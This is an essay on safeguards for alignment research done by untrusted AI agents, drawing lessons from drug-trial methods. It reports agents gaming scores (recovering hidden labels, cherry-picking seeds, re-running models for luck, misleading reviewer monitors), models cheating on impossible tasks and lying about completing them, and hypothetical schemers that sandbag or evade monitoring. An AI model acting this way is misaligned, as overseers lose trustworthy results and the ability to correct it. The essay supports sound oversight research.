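# Safeguards for alignment research when an untrusted AI proposes the methods and helps test them: lessons from drug trials

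## An AI that proposes alignment methods and helps test them

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI models behave as their developers and users intend. An alignment method is a training or design technique meant to bring that about. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers of the kind they rated highly. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, lists this method in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, along with a variant in which an AI supplies the feedback. (A system card is the long public document in which a developer describes how it trained and tested a model.)

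Until recently, people both invented and tested these methods. Developers now give part of both jobs to AI agents, models that can write code, run it and work through a task over many steps. An automated alignment researcher is an agent that proposes alignment methods, runs the experiments and reports the results. Anthropic ran two experiments with such agents in 2026. The agent is a proposer, meaning whoever puts forward a method and gains if it passes. It is also at least partly the tester, meaning whoever runs, scores or analyses the test. Drug companies have held both roles for decades, so people in medicine have had a long time to find out what goes wrong.

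### The generation-by-generation plan

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues for automating this work despite the risks, because learning to build a superintelligent AI safely could take an enormous amount of research and there may be little time for it. If AI speeds up research on making models more capable while research on making them safe still depends on a small number of slow humans, the humans will probably run out of time. His target is an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who could build the superintelligence with human labour alone could build the AI researcher first and use its help. People could still check the work after that, and Carlsmith treats "hand-off", the stage at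 which they no longer matter to it, as a separate question.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, spell the plan out in order to criticise it. They work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Number the successive models Agent 0, Agent 1 and so on. In each round many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on alignment methods for Agent N+1. Their results feed an "overall safety assessment", which is an estimate of

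P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence),

where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which joins the workforce that studies Agent N+2. The hope is that each model is only a little more capable than the last, so that the research for the next step stays within reach of the agent doing it. In early rounds people choose the targets and put the assessment together. Later on the agents invent the metrics and increasingly draft the assessments, and the people sit in something like the position of a funding body reading its grantees' reports.

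For this to work, Agent 0 must not be scheming, and every later assessment must be right. If each round had a 2% chance of clearing a scheming model, the chance over ten independent rounds would be about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). But the rounds aren't independent, because a scheming model that has been cleared helps write the evidence on its successor. Bowkis and colleagues worry mostly about a failure that requires no scheming, in which the evidence contains errors that nobody notices and the developer confidently deploys a misaligned model. That is worse than finding no working method, because then the staff would know they had failed.

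### How much of this already happens

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from 1% in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story. AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research, though Anthropic said that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any part of what it measured. The 26% estimate used ratings from the company's own models, which is a small example of relying on AI to evaluate AI work. Claude's research judgement has also improved. An internal experiment tested whether it could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions, and its score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

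The 26% covers AI research of every kind, and most of that isn't alignment research. The closest figures for safety work are shares of computing power. In a sample week in July, safety received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for all AI research, but 12% of the computing power used for research that AI itself carried out. Both shares are low estimates, because Anthropic counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. If the two figures are comparable, AI's share of the safety research was about twice its share of research overall, at least as measured by computing power.

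Outsiders can check little of this. Information about automated AI research depends almost wholly on patchy, voluntary company disclosures, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators into the company to monitor such numbers, as it explains in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has already spent about 11 weeks with the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers credited much of the speed-up to AI, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But readers can't check much of the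 assessment themselves, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Models now do some of the work on the tests themselves. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.6 card that it had used the model extensively "to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results, and fix issues under time pressure". It acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could influence the tools meant to measure it. It judged this risk small for Opus 4.6, on the grounds that its training practices are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals and that it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The lack of evidence is weaker support than it looks, since some of the tests that found nothing may have run on infrastructure that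 the model had helped to debug. OpenAI described a similar practice in its launch announcement *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, writing that the team had used early versions of the model to debug its training and diagnose its test results.

In April 2026, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the general public, review a near-final draft of the alignment section of Claude Opus 4.7's system card. Mythos Preview also had access to relevant staff discussions. According to the commentary *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026), it wrote that the draft was a fair summary, but that some of the headline points were milder than the detail beneath them and that staff had put the assessment together under considerable time pressure. These criticisms are sensible, but they came from a model by the same developer, and readers have no independent way to tell what it missed.

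The extent of this practice is disputed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes commentary on AI, complained in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* that most of the card was Claude evaluating Claude with minimal or no human supervision. This is one reader's impression, but Anthropic says its release decision involved an internal team that critiques the capability findings and consultation with outside experts.

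### What makes alignment research hard to judge

METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Much of alignment research isn't like that. Bowkis and colleagues, following the alignment researcher Jan Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, as they often do about what a research paper implies. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can see whether a picture shows a bus, even though it is hard to specify what makes it a picture of a bus. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgement on them is systematically flawed, so asking more people doesn't help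 much.

Any safety assessment requires at least two judgments. A developer can't put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so it has to use proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins such as a score on an honesty test. Somebody has to judge how much each proxy reveals about what the model would do in that position, and then how strong the combined evidence is. Suppose that each of five tests has a one-in-five chance of missing a scheming model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is one in 3,125. If they all fail for the same reason, the chance is still one in five. For real tests, the chance is somewhere between these two figures and very hard to estimate.

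Carlsmith is more hopeful about part of this. He distinguishes work where the main question is whether some number went up from normal science, which has experiments and testable predictions, and from conceptual research, where people have little to go on except thinking about it. He thinks a lot of alignment research looks like normal science, which humanity has a pretty good record of judging. Bowkis and colleagues would answer that the experiment may be normal science, but the inference from it to a safe model is not. They seem to be right about full safety assessments. A narrower claim, such as that a given method reduced lying on a given test, is much closer to what Carlsmith has in mind, and a trial can settle that kind of claim.

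Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output, such as a piece of research, from evaluating the process that produced it. A person evaluates the output by reading the paper and rerunning the code, perhaps with other AIs helping to find faults (researchers call this help "scalable oversight"). They evaluate the process by studying how the developer trained the model, what its internals look like, and how it behaves on tasks where people can check the answers. Honest work on many checkable problems is some reason to trust the same model on a problem that nobody can check. Most evaluation in ordinary life mixes the two approaches. For example, a patient follows a doctor's advice partly because it makes sense and partly because the doctor is licensed.

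Both approaches have limits. Carlsmith doubts that AI assistance would let average online gig workers judge new research in string theory, and people checking the work of very capable models may end up in a similar position. Studying the process depends on the model behaving the same way whether or not anyone can check its work.

### Three kinds of proposer

Whether that last assumption holds depends on the kind of proposer. An honest but fallible proposer tries to find out whether its method works and sometimes gets it wrong. Its mistakes can still ruin a test. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming under the file name "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. Such errors could make the method look better or worse than it is, but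 because developers train models to win human approval, the errors that remain tend to be ones people don't notice.

A score-seeking proposer pursues whatever score the developer rewards, by any available means. If it can see the test questions, it will fit the method to them, and if it can choose among analyses, it will report the most flattering one. This takes no long-term planning, and Bowkis and colleagues don't count such isolated cheating as scheming. Models from 2026 do cheat under pressure. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are a worst case, since cheating is the only way to pass, but an agent is in a similar position when its alignment method doesn't work and its reward depends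 on a good result.

A scheming proposer has a hidden objective and can use the test to advance it. Carlsmith says it might sabotage the research or deliberately withhold good work, which researchers call sandbagging. In a test of an alignment method, a schemer might pass a method that leaves a hidden objective in its successor, or wreck the trial of a method that would have removed one. Bad results can therefore mislead as much as good ones, whereas a score-seeker biases results only upward. A schemer would also work carefully wherever it expected a check, so a good record on checkable tasks loses most of its value as evidence. Carlsmith thinks that getting safe, expert-level research out of a scheming model would probably require strong ways of evaluating the output itself, and he finds the prospect "quite scary".

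A single good result could have come from a fallible proposer, a score-seeking one or a schemer. An untrusted model is one whose honesty nobody has established. A developer who relies on one has to plan for the schemer, even if the developer thinks the other two are much more likely.

### How a drug trial works

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people. Its sponsor is the organization that pays for it and usually controls its data. For a new drug, the sponsor is normally the company that hopes to sell it.

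In a hypothetical trial of a pill for high blood pressure, a computer randomly assigns half of the 400 patients to the pill and half to a placebo, a dummy pill that looks the same. This randomisation prevents anyone from steering healthier patients towards the real pill, and it means the two groups differ at the start only by chance. The trial is also blinded, which means that neither the patients nor the doctors who take the readings know who is getting which pill, so their hopes can't affect the result. Before the trial starts, the sponsor names a primary outcome, the one measure that will decide whether the trial succeeded, such as the change in systolic blood pressure after 12 weeks.

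Suppose pressure falls by an average of 3 points more in the pill group, and the changes in individual patients have a standard deviation of 15 points. With 200 patients in each group, the standard error of the difference is 15 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 1.5, so the observed difference is two standard errors. If the pill did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, slightly less than 5% of the time. That percentage is the p-value, and a result is conventionally called statistically significant if its p-value is under 5%. The p-value is not the probability that the pill is useless, and it doesn't show whether a 3-point difference matters to a patient. Trials need a primary outcome because a sponsor that measured ten unrelated outcomes and picked one afterwards would have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one significant result for a pill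 with no effect.

The company proposes the drug and largely runs the test. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, then reviews the evidence and decides whether the company may sell the drug. The regulator can refuse or ask for another trial.

### The parallel with an untrusted AI

Medicine can't reliably sort honest drug companies from dishonest ones in advance, and its main safeguards aim to produce tests whose results deserve some belief whoever runs them. Randomisation stops a sponsor from favouring its own drug, whether knowingly or not. Naming the primary outcome in advance stops it from choosing a flattering measure later, whatever its motive. A developer with an untrusted model needs the same kind of test, since it doesn't know whether its model is honest. AI laboratories even have some advantages over hospitals. They can rerun an experiment on an exact copy of the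 same model, and they can watch the proposer more closely than anyone watches a drug company. Anthropic said publicly in September that it screens every action its internal research agents take before the action goes ahead, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions, KSL reported.

The comparison with drug trials may fail in several ways. A model, unlike a pill, can sometimes detect that it is being tested. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.7's internal sense of being tested, deception rose modestly, and *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* quotes the company's conclusion that "some of the model's apparent honesty may be contingent on evaluation-like circumstances". Tests of alignment methods measure proxies, whereas drug trials can count strokes and deaths directly. A drug company is known to favor its own drug because it wants to sell it, but nobody knows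 which results a scheming model would favor. The company's employees are separate people who can resign or talk to a journalist, whereas copies of one model may share the same blind spots and hidden objective. Doctors have caught many mistakes after a drug reached patients, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that a wrong assessment of a powerful model could be catastrophic before anyone catches the error. It is also far from clear how well medicine's safeguards have worked against ordinary commercial interest, let alone how well they would work against an adversary that might be better at research than the people checking it.

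## Anthropic's two experiments with automated alignment researchers

In both of its 2026 experiments, Anthropic gave its agents crisp alignment problems, where a program can score the result. The April experiment had one problem, nine agents and fairly light safeguards, and some of the agents found ways to cheat. The August experiment had ten problems and many more safeguards, apparently in part because of what went wrong in April. Neither team reported signs of scheming, so the results mostly show the behavior of fallible and score-seeking proposers.

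### The April problem: a weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI models more capable than themselves. This is hard to study before such models exist, so researchers use weak-to-strong supervision as a small-scale stand-in. A weak model, the teacher, labels training examples and gets many of them wrong. Researchers then train a stronger model, the student, on those labels. A student that only imitates its teacher will also learn the teacher's mistakes. With the right training method, the student may become more accurate than its teacher, because it already has much of the ability it needs and the labels only have to bring that out.

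Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (S − T) / (C − T)

Here T is the teacher's accuracy on a test, S is the accuracy of a student that learned from the teacher's labels, and C is the accuracy the same student reaches if it learns from correct labels. Suppose T is 60% and C is 80%. A student that reaches 75% using the teacher's labels has a PGR of (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels. In this example, a one-point change in the student's accuracy changes PGR by 0.05, so small errors in measuring accuracy become larger errors in PGR.

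The teacher and the student were small open models from the Qwen family, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. Their main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had an isolated workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, such as trying interpretability tools (which examine a model's internals) or giving some training examples more weight than others. The agents shared a forum for findings and a store for code, and could send a method's predictions to a remote server at any time and get a PGR back. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000.

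According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a team of agents without separate starting directions soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though it still reached almost three times the human score. Prescribing a fixed workflow also hurt performance. The comparison with people is fairly loose, since the two researchers were working on existing methods and had far less time than 800 hours, but the jump from 0.23 to 0.97 is probably too large for these differences to explain most of it.

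### Whether the April result held up elsewhere

The 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could query the server as often as they liked and each query returned a score on the test data. Wen and colleagues concede that "essentially our test set is a validation set", meaning data used to choose between versions of a method, which therefore can't give an unbiased score for the version chosen. They considered limiting submissions, but a limit suppressed the gaming only when it was extremely tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and still gamed the score.

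A better test is whether the methods work on data that wasn't used to develop them. Wen and colleagues tested two of them on new datasets, where the models had to judge whether solutions to maths and coding problems were correct. They allowed themselves to tune a method's settings but not to change its parts. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still about double the human baseline. The runner-up reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code, apparently because it relied heavily on the student's initial guesses, which were much poorer for code. So at least one method's gains weren't specific to the chat data.

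The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences between chat replies. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Accounts differ on which method this was. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, as does The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. The technical report describes it as one of the top-performing ideas, with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. If the report is right, the production trial didn't use the method that scored 0.97.

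Either way, the failure is weak evidence about automated research in general, because it involved a single idea that Wen and colleagues suspect they implemented poorly. The method relies on the model's own preferences between answers, and they tried only one simple way of eliciting these from Sonnet 4. They still take the failure as a sign that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets the agents started with.

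### How the agents gamed the April score

On the maths task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer. On the coding task, an agent ran the programs against tests to see which ones worked. Both tricks give a high PGR without showing how to learn from a weak teacher. One agent recovered some of the hidden labels by changing its answers and watching how its score changed. In an extreme case of picking lucky results, an agent trained many models that differed only in their random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made in training), kept the best and used it to train the next generation.

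Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified entries that used tricks like those on the maths and code tasks, but this deals only with the cheating the researchers noticed. None of them had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. The team had used the chat task for the main experiment partly because shortcuts were harder to find there.

A held-out test, which the proposer neither sees nor optimises against, protects against a trick only if the trick fails on the new data. Wen and colleagues deliberately included harder or less familiar test questions for maths and code, but methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on those too, because the patterns carried over. The researchers concluded that people should test the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

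Claude isn't the only model that behaves this way. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues asked agents from several developers to train small models to do better on standard tests. The agents often noted that the rules forbade training on test data. Even so, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly gamed a test of whether models can call software functions correctly. In its ten-hour runs, it did so with three of the four starting models.

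### The August set-up

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) moved on to ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each, they picked a small open model with plenty of room for improvement. Four Claude agents surveyed the literature, and then five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent chose an idea, wrote a program to train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, received a score and posted the result to a forum and leaderboard that all five could read. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total.

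The score resembles PGR, but the top of the scale is a perfect result. For each benchmark (a standard set of test questions with a scoring rule), the share of the safety gap that a method closes is

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. For shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.57, but the geometric mean is 0.4. The geometric mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. This makes it hard to get a good score by doing well on one benchmark and neglecting the rest.

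Chen and colleagues argue that such tasks are comparatively safe to hand over to agents because people can test whether a method works using a benchmark fixed in advance, rather than relying on flawed human judgement. This partly answers Bowkis and colleagues' worry about fuzzy tasks, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks are only proxies for behaviour in real use.

### The safeguards, in order

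Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper, without results, explaining why the failure happens and why its method should help. The paper had to cite at least five earlier works and set out the training objective, data and settings. The system then froze the text and later published it beside the score, so the agent couldn't change its rationale once it knew the result. This resembles preregistration in medicine, where researchers put a study's plan on a dated public record before the study starts.

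Freezing the paper does not limit the number of attempts. An agent whose method doesn't work can write another paper and try again, and on most failures the agents did this well over a hundred times. The winning score can therefore be partly luck even if each paper describes its method honestly.

**Code review.** A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and approved it only if it used no benchmark data and no training data from the agent or any larger model. Without the ban on such training data, an agent could have made a small model look safer by having it copy Claude's answers. Another monitor compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if they differed in any important way or if the paper left out details needed to repeat the run. Approval applied only to the exact version reviewed, so an agent couldn't get a harmless program approved and then edit it.

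In April the agents submitted answers to individual test questions, which they could use to work out the labels. In August they submitted a trained model instead, and a program outside their control loaded it, ran the tests and returned only overall scores. The agents knew which benchmarks they were trying to improve on, how the model scored on each and roughly what would help, but they never saw a test question.

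Each failure also had a held-out test that the agents could not see, stored in files that only the evaluator's user account could open. Chen and colleagues wanted it to test the same weakness in unfamiliar material. For hallucination, meaning claims that a source doesn't support, the held-out test used a different dataset. For power seeking, it used other games from a benchmark that the agents were already optimising against, which is a less demanding test. The agents knew that a held-out test existed but not which one it was.

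A side experiment showed why it helps to use several benchmarks as well as a hidden one. A team of agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, and had only one benchmark to improve. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks that the team hadn't optimised against, the method closed 2.0% of one gap and widened the other by 11.9%.

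Safety training can make a model worse at other things, so the evaluator also checked capabilities with 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school maths problems and 200 prompts that test whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit. It disqualified a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's interval.

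That rule is quite lenient. A model that follows 70% of 200 instructions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points, and a confidence interval of about 6 points on either side. The trained model's interval is about as wide, so the two stop overlapping only when the scores are roughly 13 points apart. Chen and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points and say that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that capability is unchanged. Testing the difference between the scores directly would lower the threshold to about 9 or 10 points. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt could lower it further, since they answer the same prompts.

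The leniency let all ten reported methods pass even though instruction-following fell for every one of them, and by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five. If the methods had no real effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about one time in a thousand (1/2¹⁰). The results aren't fully independent, because they use the same 200 prompts and some start from the same model, but they are hard to attribute to luck. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described the methods as preserving general capability. The revised version says "largely preserving", which fits the evidence better, and drops "Reliably" from the title.

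The last check was an audit with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents situations that might bring out bad behaviour and talks to the model under test. A judge then scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. Chen and colleagues had used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the top methods to report, so the chosen method's score on it is slightly inflated. They did not use the audit to choose anything in the ten main runs, which makes it the cleanest test in the study.

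### What the August agents achieved

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the safety gap on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from human researchers for seven of the ten failures, and the last column gives the result of the best human idea for each. An idea that failed the capability check counts as 0%.

| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by best agent method | Gap closed by best human idea |
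|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flaw in the measure of success | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false, under pressure | 82% | 51% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in its material | 79% | 2% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its text | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | 57% | No ideas collected |
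| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage | 41% | 0% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | No ideas collected |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | No ideas collected |
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 12% |

Models trained with the top method on each leaderboard scored better than the original model on the hidden benchmarks for all ten failures. Because nobody used the hidden scores to pick these methods, this is good evidence that the agents did more than fit the visible tests. The gains also carried over when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals. In the Petri audits, the trained models behaved better than the originals for almost every failure and conversation length.

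The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. For prompt injection, the winning method lowered the audit score from the original model's 8.7 to 2.1. If 1 is a perfect score, that closes about 86% of the gap, slightly more than the 79% on the benchmarks. For deception, the audit score fell from 7.5 to about 5.7, which closes only 28% of the gap, compared with 82% on the benchmarks. The audit and the benchmarks use different scales, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. But a developer who read that 82% of the deception gap had been closed would probably expect a much more honest model than the audit found.

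Chen and colleagues also audited some of the less successful methods for these two failures. Nearly all of the improvement in audit scores came between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard. For deception, a method near the middle scored 5.4, which was no worse than the winner. The agents may have spent the later part of the search fitting the benchmarks or collecting lucky scores, without making the models any more honest. With only four methods for each failure, the researchers couldn't tell whether the improvement had stopped or had become too small to detect.

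### The comparison with 28 researchers

The human ideas came from 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety, and 2.5 years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 in all. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

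The conditions strongly favoured the agents. The people had to submit an idea without seeing how it did, whereas the agents could try something, look at the score and try again around 150 times. The agents' result is also the best of many noisy scores, which biases it upwards. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the results as a direct comparison. They see them as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing the benchmarks, agents searching for promising methods and people refining what the agents find. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have had better ideas, given more time and stronger incentives.

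Some of the headline figures make the agents' lead over humans look larger than it was. On deception, Anthropic compares the agents' 85%, an average of the winning methods from several runs, with 20% for the average human idea. That sets the best of many attempts against a typical single attempt. The best human idea closed 68% of the gap but failed the capability check, and the best one that passed closed 51%. It also relied on the same basic mechanism as the agents' winning method, which was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure.

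In another test, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues infer that the agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. The result could also mean that the starting idea matters less than the chance to test and revise it many times. If so, the people might have done much better with the same chance.

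### A weaker model trains a stronger one

The main experiments used a strong model to fix small ones, but the generation-by-generation plan requires a weaker model to fix a stronger one. Chen and colleagues tried a modest version of this by having Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, saved before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 is slightly less capable than Opus 4.8, scoring 156 against 158 on an index that combines many benchmarks. It had to address all ten failures together, and it could create training data but not change the training method.

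Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Anthropic described this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure.

Both percentages come from a Petri audit, which Sonnet 5 was also optimising against in this run. The 65% is therefore the best of more than 50 scores on the test that guided the search, and it isn't the independent check that made the audit useful in the main experiments. The efficiency figure is hard to interpret because the released model also had to learn much more than how to avoid these ten failures. The run shows that a slightly weaker model can find data that greatly improves a stronger model's score on a known test. Chen and colleagues call it an early study, and they didn't check whether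 such gains last after further training on other tasks.

Similar set-ups used the audit as the target, on two open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The agents pushed hard against the rules. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring attempt got 48 points, but the evaluator rejected it because the model had started refusing harmless requests. The best attempt that passed got 22 points, and its confidence interval only just touched the limit for refusals. Every attempt that scored between these two failed the same check. Without a rule against excessive refusal, the agents would have appeared to improve the model's safety more than twice as much, largely by making it less useful.

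### The 39 flagged methods and the arithmetic of luck

After the main runs, a monitor read the transcripts of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and flagged 39 (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had run the same model again to get a higher score by chance. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others built training data that imitated a benchmark, and a few tried to mislead the model that reviewed their proposals. Only one of the 39 attempts, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well, reached the top three on a leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

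Re-running a model looks like a minor offence, but it can do a lot for a score. Suppose a test has 200 questions and a model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, so that its true score is 0.5. The standard error of a single run is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035.

If an agent runs the test ten times and keeps the best result, that result will on average be about 1.54 standard errors, or 0.05, above the true score. With 150 runs, the best result will on average be about 2.65 standard errors, or 0.09, too high, so the agent would report about 0.59 for a model whose true score is 0.5, no better than a coin toss. If the original model also scored 0.5, the extra 0.09 would count as closing 19% of the gap to a perfect score, although nothing had improved.

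This calculation simplifies the study's metric. The August benchmarks had about 200 questions on average, but the agents' score was a geometric mean over three to five of them, so a useless method would have to be lucky on all of them together. The calculation also assumes that chance decides every answer afresh in every run. A model that always gets the same 100 questions right would score 0.5 however often it was run. On the other hand, using a language model as a judge can add noise that the calculation leaves out. The figures show roughly how large the problem can be, but they aren't an estimate of the error in any particular result.

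Even if agents never cheat, the best score will be too high. If they try 150 different methods that are all equally good, it will be inflated by about as much as if they had re-run one method 150 times. The monitor can't flag this because there is no misconduct to find. Choosing among three finalists on the hidden benchmark introduces a smaller bias of the same kind, about 0.03 on a 200-question test if the three are equally good. Getting an unbiased score for the winner requires testing it again on data that played no part in choosing it, as the Petri audit did in the main runs.

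### Claude models in nearly every role

In the August study, different Claude models did most of the research and most of the checking.

| Job | Model |
|---|---|
| Surveying earlier research | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Proposing methods and writing the papers and code | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Reviewing the code before training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Conducting the Petri audits of the reported methods | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
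| Judging those audits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Screening transcripts for cheating | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Confirming the suspected cases | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Rating how novel the ideas were | Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 |
| Creating training data for the Opus 4.8 checkpoint | Claude Sonnet 5 |

The main exceptions were the small models under test, which came from other developers, and the benchmarks that could be scored by fixed rules, without a judge. People chose the failures and the benchmarks, and read about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it. But Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, reviewed the code and made the final decision on whether an attempt counted as cheating. If these models miss the same problems, several approvals may provide little more assurance than one.

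The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that Claude models recognised in the work of another Claude model, so the true rate could be higher. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its attempts at misbehaviour in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models might not.

Chen and colleagues similarly warn that their agents were "not strongly trying to evade detection", and that an agent that optimized harder for its score could tamper with the scoring, pick out lucky runs or fit its methods to the hidden data. The safeguards held up against agents that cheated occasionally and often wrote about it in their reasoning.

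These safeguards would do much less against a scheming agent, even one that never touched the scores. Its method could really reduce deception on every benchmark and in the audit, but still leave the model with a flaw that none of the ten categories covers. The researchers would also have had trouble noticing sandbagging, because they had only 30 untested human ideas for comparison.

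## Antidepressant trials: who paid, and what was published

In 1993 the drug company Wyeth introduced an antidepressant called Effexor. Over the next 15 years it paid for trials comparing Effexor with Prozac, a very successful drug from Eli Lilly. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. All 17 trials were randomised and double-blind, and used the same standard outcomes. But three trials are too few to prove much. Even if funding made no difference, there would be about a 12% chance that those three included at most one of Effexor's 13 wins.

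The example comes from *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024), which makes the same kind of comparison across antidepressants and antipsychotics in general. Its main sample has 509 published trials with 1,215 treatment groups.

### The same drugs under different sponsors

Simply comparing company-funded trials with the rest tells us little, because companies might spend their money on better drugs or test them against weaker alternatives. Oostrom found that they do both. She therefore compared each drug's results with and without its maker's involvement, in trials against the same alternative. She counted a drug as sponsored if its maker or marketer had funded the trial or had a declared link to one of the trial's authors.

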